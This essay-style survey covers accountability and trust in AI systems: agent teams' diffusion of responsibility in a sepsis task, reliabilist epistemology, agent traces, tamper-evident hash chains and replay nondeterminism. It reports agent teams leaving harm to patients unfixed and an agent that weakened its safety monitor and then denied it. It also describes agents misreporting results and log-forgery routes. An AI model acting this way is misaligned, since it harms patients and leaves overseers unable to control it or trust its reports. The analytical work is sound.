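Sometimes a team fails because nobody did a necessary task that wasn't assigned to anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who could not message one another.

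In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. With 28 true cases, that meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of

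(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

even without any false alarms. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of the team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

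Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the assembled program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

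This is good evidence for the mechanism but not proof, because the researchers did not assign these behaviours at random. The language model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The experiments with remedies provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team's organisation themselves. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the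 safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task with every model, and closed most of the gap between teams and single agents on the news task with all but one. All the models were versions of Claude, so the remedy may work differently with other models.

Failures like these are hard for attribution methods to handle, because those methods look for a step that went wrong. Each programmer may have delivered sound code, and the failure lies in a test that nobody ran. Any of the nine agents could have run it, so naming one as the cause is largely arbitrary.

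### Causing a failure and answering for it

The same difficulty arises among the people and companies behind a system. Suppose the employee in the hotel example relies on the wrong cap to book a room and loses money. The model developer trained the network that produced the wrong date. The product builder designed the team and left out a date check. The employer kept an expired policy on its shared drive, and the employee did not open the policy to check the figure. If any of the four had acted differently, the loss might not have happened, so each contributed to it.

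Someone who is answerable for a failure owes others an explanation and perhaps a remedy. Whether they are answerable depends on what they caused, what they had agreed to do, what they could control and what they could reasonably have known. The searcher's retrieval contributed to the failure, but there was nothing wrong with it. Conversely, a builder that promised to test the assembled product and never did may be answerable even if every faulty step ran on another company's software.

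In the hotel case, each of the four parties can blame the other three. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find one who deserves the blame, even though several of them could have prevented it.

A perfect trace could show that the writer missed the contradiction, but not whether the model developer or the product builder should answer for the writer's mistakes. The builder might prefer the criterion that picks out the first error, a wrong date from the developer's model, while the developer might prefer the point of no return, which draws attention to the missing check. They would do better to agree on their duties beforehand. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, the most reliable remedy gave one agent both the duty and the authority to keep the whole system safe, and a contract could give one company the same role.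 That company would also need access to the full trace, which in a product like this is often divided among the developer, the builder and the employer.

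## Trust based on reliability, without seeing inside

A trace records a model's inputs and outputs. Even a complete trace leaves out the computation between them, which nobody could follow even with a record of it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word fragment it produces, and checking them at one per second would take more than 6,000 years. Buijsman (2026) also points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that the individual calculations are hard to interpret, so checking them would not reveal why the system gave one answer rather than another.

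Some philosophers argue that the way people built, tested and used such a system can still justify believing its answers.

### Epistemic opacity

In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all the parts of it that bear on whether its result is right. Study can remove this opacity, as when a programmer learns how a processor's circuits carry out a short program. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person ever to know all those parts.

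Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, divide the knowledge that Humphreys requires into access and surveyability. Access fails when a computer generates and discards steps faster than anyone can take them in. Surveyability fails when the steps are available but a person doesn't have time to check them all. Mathematicians can't inspect every natural number either, but they can prove statements about all of them using methods they have reason to trust, such as induction. Durán and Formanek look for methods that could similarly justify trust in a computation without a person inspecting every step.

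### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism builds on process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Under computational reliabilism, if someone believes a claim because a reliable computation produced it, the belief is justified.

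Goldman does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek ask for reasons to think it is. On their account, a researcher who says that a verification procedure makes a simulation trustworthy must have grounds for trusting the procedure, and those grounds may need support of their own. This is closer to how scientists work, but they admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

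Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today is likely to make another tomorrow, while a bad machine that happens to make an equally good cup is not. Counting good cups is one way to find out whether a machine is reliable, but the count is not what makes it reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how the system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up.

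Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but the measure is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán calls it unreliable despite its good outputs, because nothing in the system connects facial features to any theory of what crime is or why people commit it. A high score on those photos gives no reason to believe that a new person is a criminal.

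The extra evidence that Durán wants can be compared to the prior in a Bayesian calculation. If it is worth as much as k trials without a failure, then n further clean trials put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/(n + k) instead of 3/n. With 1,000 clean trials and outside evidence worth another 9,000, the bound falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. There is no accepted way to calculate k for a careful design process or a competent team.

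### Three kinds of reliability indicator

Durán calls these pieces of evidence reliability indicators and sorts them into three kinds. The most familiar concerns technical performance. For example, a hospital can compare a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. Past failures also count as evidence. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. Its cryptic error messages and lack of a backup safety mechanism to stop a software fault from causing harm were also indicators of unreliability.

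Another kind concerns scientific practice, especially whether the system draws on established knowledge and the right experts. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its output had support that the face network's lacked, because the system worked from a graph linking diseases, genes and drugs.

The remaining kind is social. It covers the debate, testing and replication through which a community accepts or rejects a system's results. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team behind the proposal accepted limits on when the result applied. Durán uses this case to show that good engineering and good science can still miss something that only outside criticism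 brings up.

An employer might assess the expense assistant by its results on old claims, whether accountants helped write its rules, and what happened when employees disputed its decisions. A general assistant is harder to assess this way because no single body of knowledge covers everything people ask it. Durán also leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, so two careful people could agree on all the indicators and still disagree about whether to trust the system.

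### Rare but grave errors

Humphreys himself objected to judging algorithms by their reliability. He argued that an error can be too rare to affect a system's success rate, yet serious enough that people should stop treating the system as a source of knowledge. Durán (2025) responds to this argument in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Such an error occurs when a face-matching program with an excellent record places an innocent person at a crime scene. Another led the Ariane 5 rocket to break up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to store a velocity reading in a format too small for the number.

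Durán replies that the right response depends on what went wrong.

| Source of the error | Example | What Durán recommends |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault | A one-off miscalculation | Keep the assessment, after checking that the error does not recur |
| Changed conditions | A face matcher meets people in surgical masks | Suspend the assessment until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system |
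| The wrong indicator | Accuracy on ID photos as evidence about criminality | Replace the indicator and reassess |
| A missing indicator | NarxCare, a drug-risk score, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name | Let doctors and researchers scrutinise the result and overrule it |

Durán suggests telling random faults from systematic ones by running the system again under similar conditions. If the same grave error appears in independent runs, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. For language models, the absence of a repeat is much weaker evidence that the error was random. Suppose an assistant misfiles a certain kind of claim 1% of the time. After one such error, a rerun will almost certainly come out right, so the error will look like bad luck even though the 1% rate is a lasting property of the system. It would take about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing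 the error again.

Part of Humphreys's worry is about cost. If the assistant saves the employer $5 on each claim but one claim in 10,000 leads to a $100,000 loss, the losses average $10 per claim, twice the savings. The employer should not use the assistant, even though it is right 99.99% of the time. There can therefore be good reason not to rely on a system even if it is reliable.

### Errors that nobody can trace

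Systems that generate text, images or molecular structures also make errors that did not come from their training data or their input. Rathkopf (2026) argues in *From Hallucination to Reliability* that these hallucinations are inevitable, because no training set contains enough information to settle every case in such a vast space of possible outputs. Engineers also can't trace a hallucination to a faulty part and repair it. Ramón Alvarado thinks this creates a dilemma for computational reliabilism. In his view, rigorous use of a system requires knowing how and why it fails, so reliabilists must either look inside the system after all or accept that their indicators are too weak for serious science.

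Rathkopf's solution is to assess the whole workflow instead of the model. His main case is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of molecules. It sometimes predicts a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. To limit these errors, the system generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking penalises structures with extensive overlap between atoms in different chains and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, as shapeless stretches usually are. A separate part of the network, trained to predict errors, then scores each region of the top-ranked structure so that biologists know which parts to doubt. The developers checked the ranking and the scores on data they had not used for training.

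SEEDS, a weather model, instead limits the effect of any one bad forecast by generating several hundred more from a few conventional ones. In a set of 512, a single physically impossible forecast counts for only about 0.2% of the result. This protection depends on such forecasts being fairly rare and not all wrong in the same way, so the developers also compared the resulting probabilities with past weather.

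The reply works well for these cases, but Rathkopf acknowledges that it requires mature knowledge of the subject. Biologists knew a lot about shapeless proteins before AlphaFold existed, and the legal deadlines in Huyut's simulated bank were clear enough for ordinary code to check. Someone asking an assistant whether to change careers has no comparable way to filter out bad answers.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

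Buijsman objects that people may not make better decisions when they use a reliable system's answers. In one study he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by an AI system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI system's help. Those given a system that was 85% accurate made worse decisions and put in less effort than those given one that was 75% accurate.

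Buijsman thinks explanations would help people decide when to follow an AI system's advice. The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments, common explanation methods have done little to improve people's decisions, but they have also done little to improve people's understanding of the systems. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check did reduce overreliance. Buijsman also argues that people need to know the reasoning behind a decision to challenge it. He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results overall, his argument from outcomes does not count against it.

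Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, offer a way to answer him, which is to assess the person and the AI system together as one process. The team achieves complementarity if

team's error < the smaller of (person's error, AI system's error)

In the hotel study, the error rate was 46.1% for people with advice, 44.5% for people alone and 14% for the AI system alone, so the team did worse than either of its members. Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as one reliability indicator among several, because two poor judges can achieve it and still be wrong most of the time. A team can also do well on average but badly for a particular group of people.

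This reply saves reliabilism by accepting Buijsman's main point. A hospital that buys an accurate diagnostic system can't rely on the accuracy figure alone. It also needs evidence about how its own doctors use the system, and that evidence may no longer apply when the doctors' habits or the system changes.

### Trust among scientists

Scientists routinely depend on work that they don't have the expertise to check. Many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because scientists can trust one another in a moral sense, as people who could be dishonest or careless and would have to answer for it. On this view, scientists can rely on an instrument because someone who understands it can vouch for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that essentially opaque AI does not fit this account, because no one fully understands how such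 a system reaches its results and so no one can take full, informed responsibility for them. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well, but that their theory covers only reliance, not responsibility.

One possible reply is that people can take responsibility for something without understanding every step of it. Doctors have long prescribed treatments without knowing why they work, and they answer for the choice of treatment, the dose and the monitoring. The developers of an AI system can answer for how they tested it and what they claimed about it. Durán's social indicators also involve people who can be held to account for their criticism and replies.

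The reply only partly solves the problem. A developer can choose how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer missed tumours. But a trained network may have learned to flag tumours more readily in some patients than in others, without anyone having chosen this or perhaps even knowing about it. A colleague who made such a trade-off could explain and defend it, whereas with the network the most anyone can promise is to look for such patterns and correct the ones they find.

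### Which process does a run belong to?

Reliability belongs to a type of process, because a single run is either right or wrong. But every run belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made this objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). A man who looks out of his window and believes he sees a maple tree is using vision, using vision in daylight, and identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves. These types can have different success rates, so reliabilism needs a principled way to select the type that determines whether his belief is justified.

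The problem arises in practice with AI systems. Suppose an expense assistant files a claim the day after an update, and the employer accepts an error rate of up to 2%. The figures below are invented.

| Description of the process | Checked runs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, in any product | 100,000 tasks of all kinds | 5,000 | 5% |
| The product, in all its versions | 3,000 expense claims | 30 | 1% |
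| The exact configuration | 40 expense claims since the update | 0 | Below about 7%, with 95% confidence |

All three descriptions are true of the same run, but the employer should reject the claim's result under the first and accept it under the second. Under the third, there is too little evidence to decide.

The model's record is too broad, since it includes tasks such as translation and programming that have little to do with expenses. The product's record covers the right task but mixes several configurations. All 30 errors might have come from a version the company has since withdrawn, or the new version might have a fault that none of the others had. The exact configuration includes everything the company can change, but if the company updates it often, it may never build up much of a record. If the employer looks even more narrowly, at only this configuration on this particular claim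 with randomness turned off, the process is either always right or always wrong. Its reliability then depends on whether the answer is correct, which is what the employer wanted to find out.

The philosopher Jack Lyons proposes that the relevant type consists of the exact procedure plus every variable that affects how it runs. For an AI system, that type is close to the exact configuration. This is a principled answer to Conee and Feldman, but it leaves the employer with 40 claims.

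The employer can learn more by testing which differences matter, for example by running old claims through the new version to see whether the previous version's record still applies. The most useful description is the broadest one that covers only changes that don't affect the task, and only testing can show how broad that is. The kind of task and the setting also belong in the description. Ariane 4's guidance software had a good record, but that record did not apply to a rocket with a different flight path. Durán notes that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

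### Character as a ground for trust

An accountant who changes jobs gets new software, instructions and colleagues, but her new employer still takes an old reference seriously because honesty is supposed to be a trait she brings with her. If AI systems also had traits that survived a change of configuration, people could rely on them even when the exact configuration had almost no track record.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) uses Aristotle's ethics to distinguish an AI system that has a lasting disposition to behave well from one whose outputs merely meet with its evaluators' approval. Aristotle called a stable disposition to feel and act in certain ways a *hexis*. Zare's distinction resembles the one Aristotle drew between the virtuous person and the merely continent person, who does the right thing against a contrary inclination. Outputs alone may not show which kind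 of system is being evaluated, because the two differ in what they would do if the circumstances changed.

Zare therefore proposes testing a disposition by intervening and seeing whether it holds. Researchers first need an independent standard for what counts as a good response in a class of situations. They can then disturb the system's internal state, move it to unfamiliar situations or change its incentives, and check whether its behaviour still meets the standard. A real disposition should also persist when the wording changes and when there is no sign of approval. For the expense assistant, a tester might remove the instruction to confirm before submitting, or add that the company rewards speed. If the assistant stops asking for confirmation, its caution came from the configuration.

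Zare concludes that current language models do not have character. In one study Zare cites, the ranking of values that models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. In another, researchers could adjust a model's character traits by changing its internal signals, which suggests that a persona is more like an adjustable setting than a commitment. Zare argues that character would require three further things: internal states that matter to the system's continued operation, a history that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that connects the two.

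These conditions are stricter than trust requires. A bridge has a stable disposition to carry traffic without any history or sense of itself. Zare acknowledges that the conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. A system could meet all of them and have stable but bad goals, and one that cared about its own survival could be dangerous. A company may even prefer values that it can change with an instruction, because mistakes are then easier to correct. Zare's test is useful without the rest of the theory, since a system that kept behaving well through all these changes would be more dependable whether or not it had character.

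### What questionnaires leave out

Developers and researchers often try to measure such dispositions by asking models questions. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do.

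Drawing conclusions about an agent from a questionnaire requires assuming that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a harness, and that this behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they consider neglected, and identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and an agent at work.

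| | Questionnaire | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A short description that states the morally relevant facts | Emails, files and chat messages in which those facts may be buried |
| Output | Usually a choice from a list | A sequence of tool calls, each of which may look harmless |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Many steps, each affected by the results of earlier ones |
| Processing | The model alone | Plans, memory and reasoning that the harness prompts or supplies |

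They also cite evidence that these differences matter. Models often give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. If the answers are meant to predict what the model would do, some must be wrong. In several studies, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when running as agents. In another study, researchers took a model that already behaved badly and gave it standard training based on human ratings. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks it did as an agent.

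Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is less relevant. For instance, one harness raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that a harness can change what a model can do, but a more capable agent isn't necessarily less honest. They call their case preliminary and say it is still an open question how far answers carry over.

A more direct method is to run the model as an agent in several harnesses and compare its behavior. If the model has a stable disposition, an analysis of variance should show a large effect of the model and little effect of the harness or the interaction between the two. In Huyut's simulated bank, deepseek-v4.1-flash came closer to this pattern than qwen3.8-flash-next, but the evidence of a real difference was only suggestive, and all five harnesses were in the same bank. A company that wanted to rely on the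 steadier model elsewhere would have to repeat the comparison with its own harness and kinds of cases.

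## Trust based on records of what the system did

Evidence of reliability describes how a system performs over many cases. A person whose bank has refused her a loan wants to know what happened in her case, and she can't tell from a 1% error rate whether her refusal was an error. If the bank kept the right records, she or someone acting for her can check.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that those records have to cover more than the run itself. His principle of traceability, from *Outlining Traceability* (2021), requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that some older engineering definitions of traceability are just as broad. One of them includes how well each element of a software product "establishes its reason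 for existing".

An example from Kroll's *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) helps explain why the purpose matters. A lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and are therefore better risks. A complete log of one decision would contain the clothing score and the approval, and would show no error. The fault is using clothing as evidence at all, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. To find that fault, an investigator would need records of how the lender designed and validated the model.

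Kroll also holds that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever deploys one must have had reasons to think it fit for its purpose. On this view, the people who chose to use the system should explain their reasons, rather than the network's arithmetic. Those reasons may be bad or unrecorded, and Kroll accepts that developers too often apply machine learning without considering what the results should capture.

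Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, extend the idea across organisations. Decision provenance covers the chain of inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, much as a manufacturer tracks parts through a supply chain. A bank's refusal of a loan may depend on a credit agency's figure, which came from another lender, and the refusal may later affect what other banks decide. People usually lose sight of the data when it passes from one organisation to another. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) objects that this literature explains what should be traceable without mapping where tracing fails in a large recommendation system that people use.

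### What a trace should contain

The record of an AI agent's run is called a trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for each step, who or what acted, the inputs, the intended action, the tool request and response, the resulting state and the outcome of any check. A label such as "selected tool A" is not enough, because nobody can reassess a choice without knowing the information and constraints behind it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adds that each step needs a number and a link to the earlier step whose output it used. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds the permission under which the agent acted.

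| Part of the trace | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The exact text sent to the model at each call | What information the model had |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, harness, system prompt and tools, and the settings | Which system made the decision |
| Memory | Notes read and written, with their origin | Whether an earlier session could have contributed |
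| Tool calls | The program, its exact inputs and its result | What came in from outside and what the agent changed there |
| Authority | The policy version, the permission and the person who granted it | Who allowed the action |
| Links | A run identifier, step numbers and the source of each input | The order of events and the path of each piece of data |

If the records omit the system's configuration, nobody can tell which version made a disputed decision. Traces also often omit what authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy permitted the message. Developers can debug the system without that information, but a customer with a complaint may need it.

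### One refused loan

Suppose an applicant asks her bank for a loan with payments of €250 a month. On 12 October 2026, the bank's assistant recommends refusing the loan, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The trace, invented for this example, contains six steps.

| Step | What the trace contains | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application | Take-home pay of €2,500 a month; debt payments of €600 a month | The applicant |
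| 2. Memory read | A note from June: "Unsure whether her contract will be renewed" | An earlier chat with the assistant |
| 3. Tool call | Debt payments of €850 a month | The credit agency |
| 4. Calculation | (€850 + €250) / €2,500 = 44% | Ordinary software |
| 5. Model call | Steps 1 to 4, plus version 12 of the lending policy: refuse above 40% unless income is secure. The response recommends refusal because of high debt payments | The model |
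| 6. Confirmation | The officer's account confirms the refusal nine seconds after opening the case | The bank's authorisation server |

The applicant and the credit agency disagree about €250 a month, which is enough to change the bank's decision. Her own figure gives (€600 + €250) / €2,500 = 34%, which is below the limit. Perhaps she has repaid a loan that the agency still lists. Without the trace, she would know only that the bank considered her debts too high, and not which entry to ask the agency to check.

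Other questions need evidence from elsewhere.

| Question | Why the trace can't answer it | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Is the €850 correct? | The trace contains only what the agency returned | The agency's and the earlier lender's records |
| Is 40% a sensible limit? | The run applied the policy without testing it | Records of how the bank chose the limit |
| Did the note from June affect the recommendation? | The note was in the context, but so was everything else | Repeated runs with and without the note |
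| Did the officer consider the case? | A confirmation records a click, not a thought | An interview, or the officer's times on other cases |
| Was the stated reason the real one? | The reason is part of the model's output | Tests of whether its stated reasoning is faithful |

The note from June could matter because the policy makes an exception for secure income. In Hagar's election experiment, one sentence of memory changed which sources models cited, so the note could plausibly have had an effect here, but its presence in the context doesn't prove that it did. Even experts who have a trace often disagree about which step caused a failure.

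### Making changes to the log detectable

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the trace. Suppose the applicant complains, and someone at the bank changes the officer's nine seconds to 90. A hash chain would make that change detectable.

A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method, nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash is calculated from both the entry and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks whether agents have permission to act, calculates each hash from the previous hash and the entry's number and contents.

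A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand:

hash = remainder of (7 × previous hash + entry number + figure) when divided by 97

The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash. For entry 2, the original calculation is 7 × 75 + 2 + 9 = 536, which leaves a remainder of 51.

| Entry | Figure | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Debt payments | 850 | 75 | 75 |
| 2. Seconds before the officer confirmed | 9 | 51 | 35 |
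| 3. Time of the refusal letter (14:05) | 1405 | 19 | 4 |

If someone changes only the figure in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 35 but finds 51 in the log. Replacing the 51 with 35 moves the mismatch to entry 3, where the auditor now gets 4 but finds 19. Replacing the 19 with 4 as well removes the mismatch. The auditor can then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original newest hash, 19, from someone the forger doesn't control.

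The toy formula is too weak for real use, since 106 seconds would give the same hash as 9. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. An outside copy is still needed with a stronger function, because an administrator can recalculate SHA-256 hashes as easily as an auditor can. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this weakness in its own release, where one administrator controls both the log and the software that verifies it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states more generally that relying on an operator's own tamper-evident log still requires trusting the operator.

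The outside copy can go to a timestamping service, an auditor or a public ledger. The bank doesn't need to share the log itself, since the hash alone is enough for a later comparison. However, an administrator could rewrite any entries made since the last deposit without leaving a mismatch. If the bank deposits a hash only at midnight, that could be a full day's entries.

### Events that never reached the log

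Deleting entry 3 leaves a chain with the hashes 75 and 51, which is still valid because the beginning of a valid chain is always valid. An outside party that holds the newest hash and the number of entries can detect this deletion, but cannot detect events that the software never recorded. If the assistant had asked the credit agency twice and logged only the second result, every hash would still match.

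*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) treats completeness as a problem in its own right and warns that it is hardest to maintain when a system is under stress, such as during a database or network failure. Several published designs save records after the action or let the action proceed if logging fails. The alternative is to block any action that the system can't record, so a logging fault would, for example, stop a bank from processing loans.

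An outsider can test whether an agent's log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao gives an invented example in which a law firm claims that "a person approves every external email". That claim is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and to one version of a policy. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand through the firm's authorisation server. The evidence comes from three logs, which the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway write separately.

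For one email, all three logs match. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the claim about March is false. For a third, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost during a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether the email complied.

One proven exception would refute such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. The gateway's log provides that evidence because external email has to pass through the gateway. The log would include a message missing from the agent's log, but not one that left by another route. Zhao constructed the case for teaching, so it shows how the method works, but not how often companies' claims about their agents are true.

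Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing data. An application can record the events its programmers thought important, or the platform beneath it can record all the data that passes through. The second way is less likely to miss something, but it produces a large, complicated record and can't capture what an employee was thinking. They expect most systems to need both. They also warn that organisations have mixed motives for keeping records, because the same record can be used to clear a company of blame or to establish its liability.

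### Why a replay can differ from the original run

The bank might test whether the note from June mattered by running the case again without it. But it first needs to rerun the case several times with nothing changed, because the result may vary anyway, as it did in Liu and Han's coding tests.

Much of this variation comes from the random choice of words. A developer can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable word. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at this setting still included 80 different versions. The responses first differed at the 103rd token.

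The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. A tiny difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable words, and the model then generates every later word from a different context. The applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

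He and Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with routines that calculate in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. The fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same, and a customer who rents a model from another company usually controls neither. A replay also has to take tool results from the trace, because querying the credit agency again might return a corrected figure, and calling the bank's letter service again might send the applicant a second refusal.

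An exact replay reproduces the refusal but doesn't show whether the note caused it. To find out, the bank has to remove the note and see what changes, and the answer depends on how it handles randomness in the later steps. Mahale demonstrates this with a simple simulated chain in which a retrieval has a large effect on the outcome and the step before it has none. Redrawing the retrieval lowers the outcome from its original value of 1 to an average of 0.5. But redrawing the irrelevant step also gives an average of 0.5 if everything after it runs with fresh randomness, because the retrieval then changes too.

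Reusing the original random numbers for the later steps solves that problem. The irrelevant step then has an effect of exactly zero, and the retrieval still lowers the average by 0.5. But a result of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant, because on about one run in ten the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. Mahale wants traces to include the random numbers so that a reader can tell these cases apart.

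Reusing a random number is harder than it sounds. To choose a word, the software gives each possible word a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the word's probability. It then picks the word whose segment contains the random number.

| Next word | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Refer (to a specialist) | 0.6 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

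The random number 0.55 selects "refuse" with the note and "refer" without it. The probability of "refuse" is 0.3 in both cases, but the range of numbers that selects it has shifted. The two versions select the same word for 80% of all possible random numbers. A method called maximal coupling, which keeps the original word whenever the probabilities allow, would raise this to 90%, the highest possible.

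The gap is much wider with a vocabulary of realistic size. In one of Mahale's simulations with 100,000 possible words, a change moved 18% of the probability. The draws with and without the change agreed 82% of the time under maximal coupling, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary method. The probabilities were artificial, and Mahale has not tested maximal coupling on a language model or a working loan system. Until someone does, a bank would do better to run the case many times with and without the note and compare the refusal rates. That would estimate the note's usual effect, but it would not show whether the note was decisive on 12 October.

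### An agent's own account of its work

A model's description of what it did is another output, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened an internal safety monitoring system during a task and then denied doing so. A record of the model's actions is a useful check on such accounts only if software other than the model writes it.

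Errors in an agent's account can also be much harder to notice. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers that nine AI agents had written for a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*. Each agent tackled 15 open problems in science and computing and submitted its papers with its code and result files. A language model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity. Commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication.

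To test this, annotators checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions against the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Another 158 came from the right source, 47 came from the wrong one, and 6 did not appear as results anywhere in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were real results taken from the wrong source. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81%.

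| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different test |
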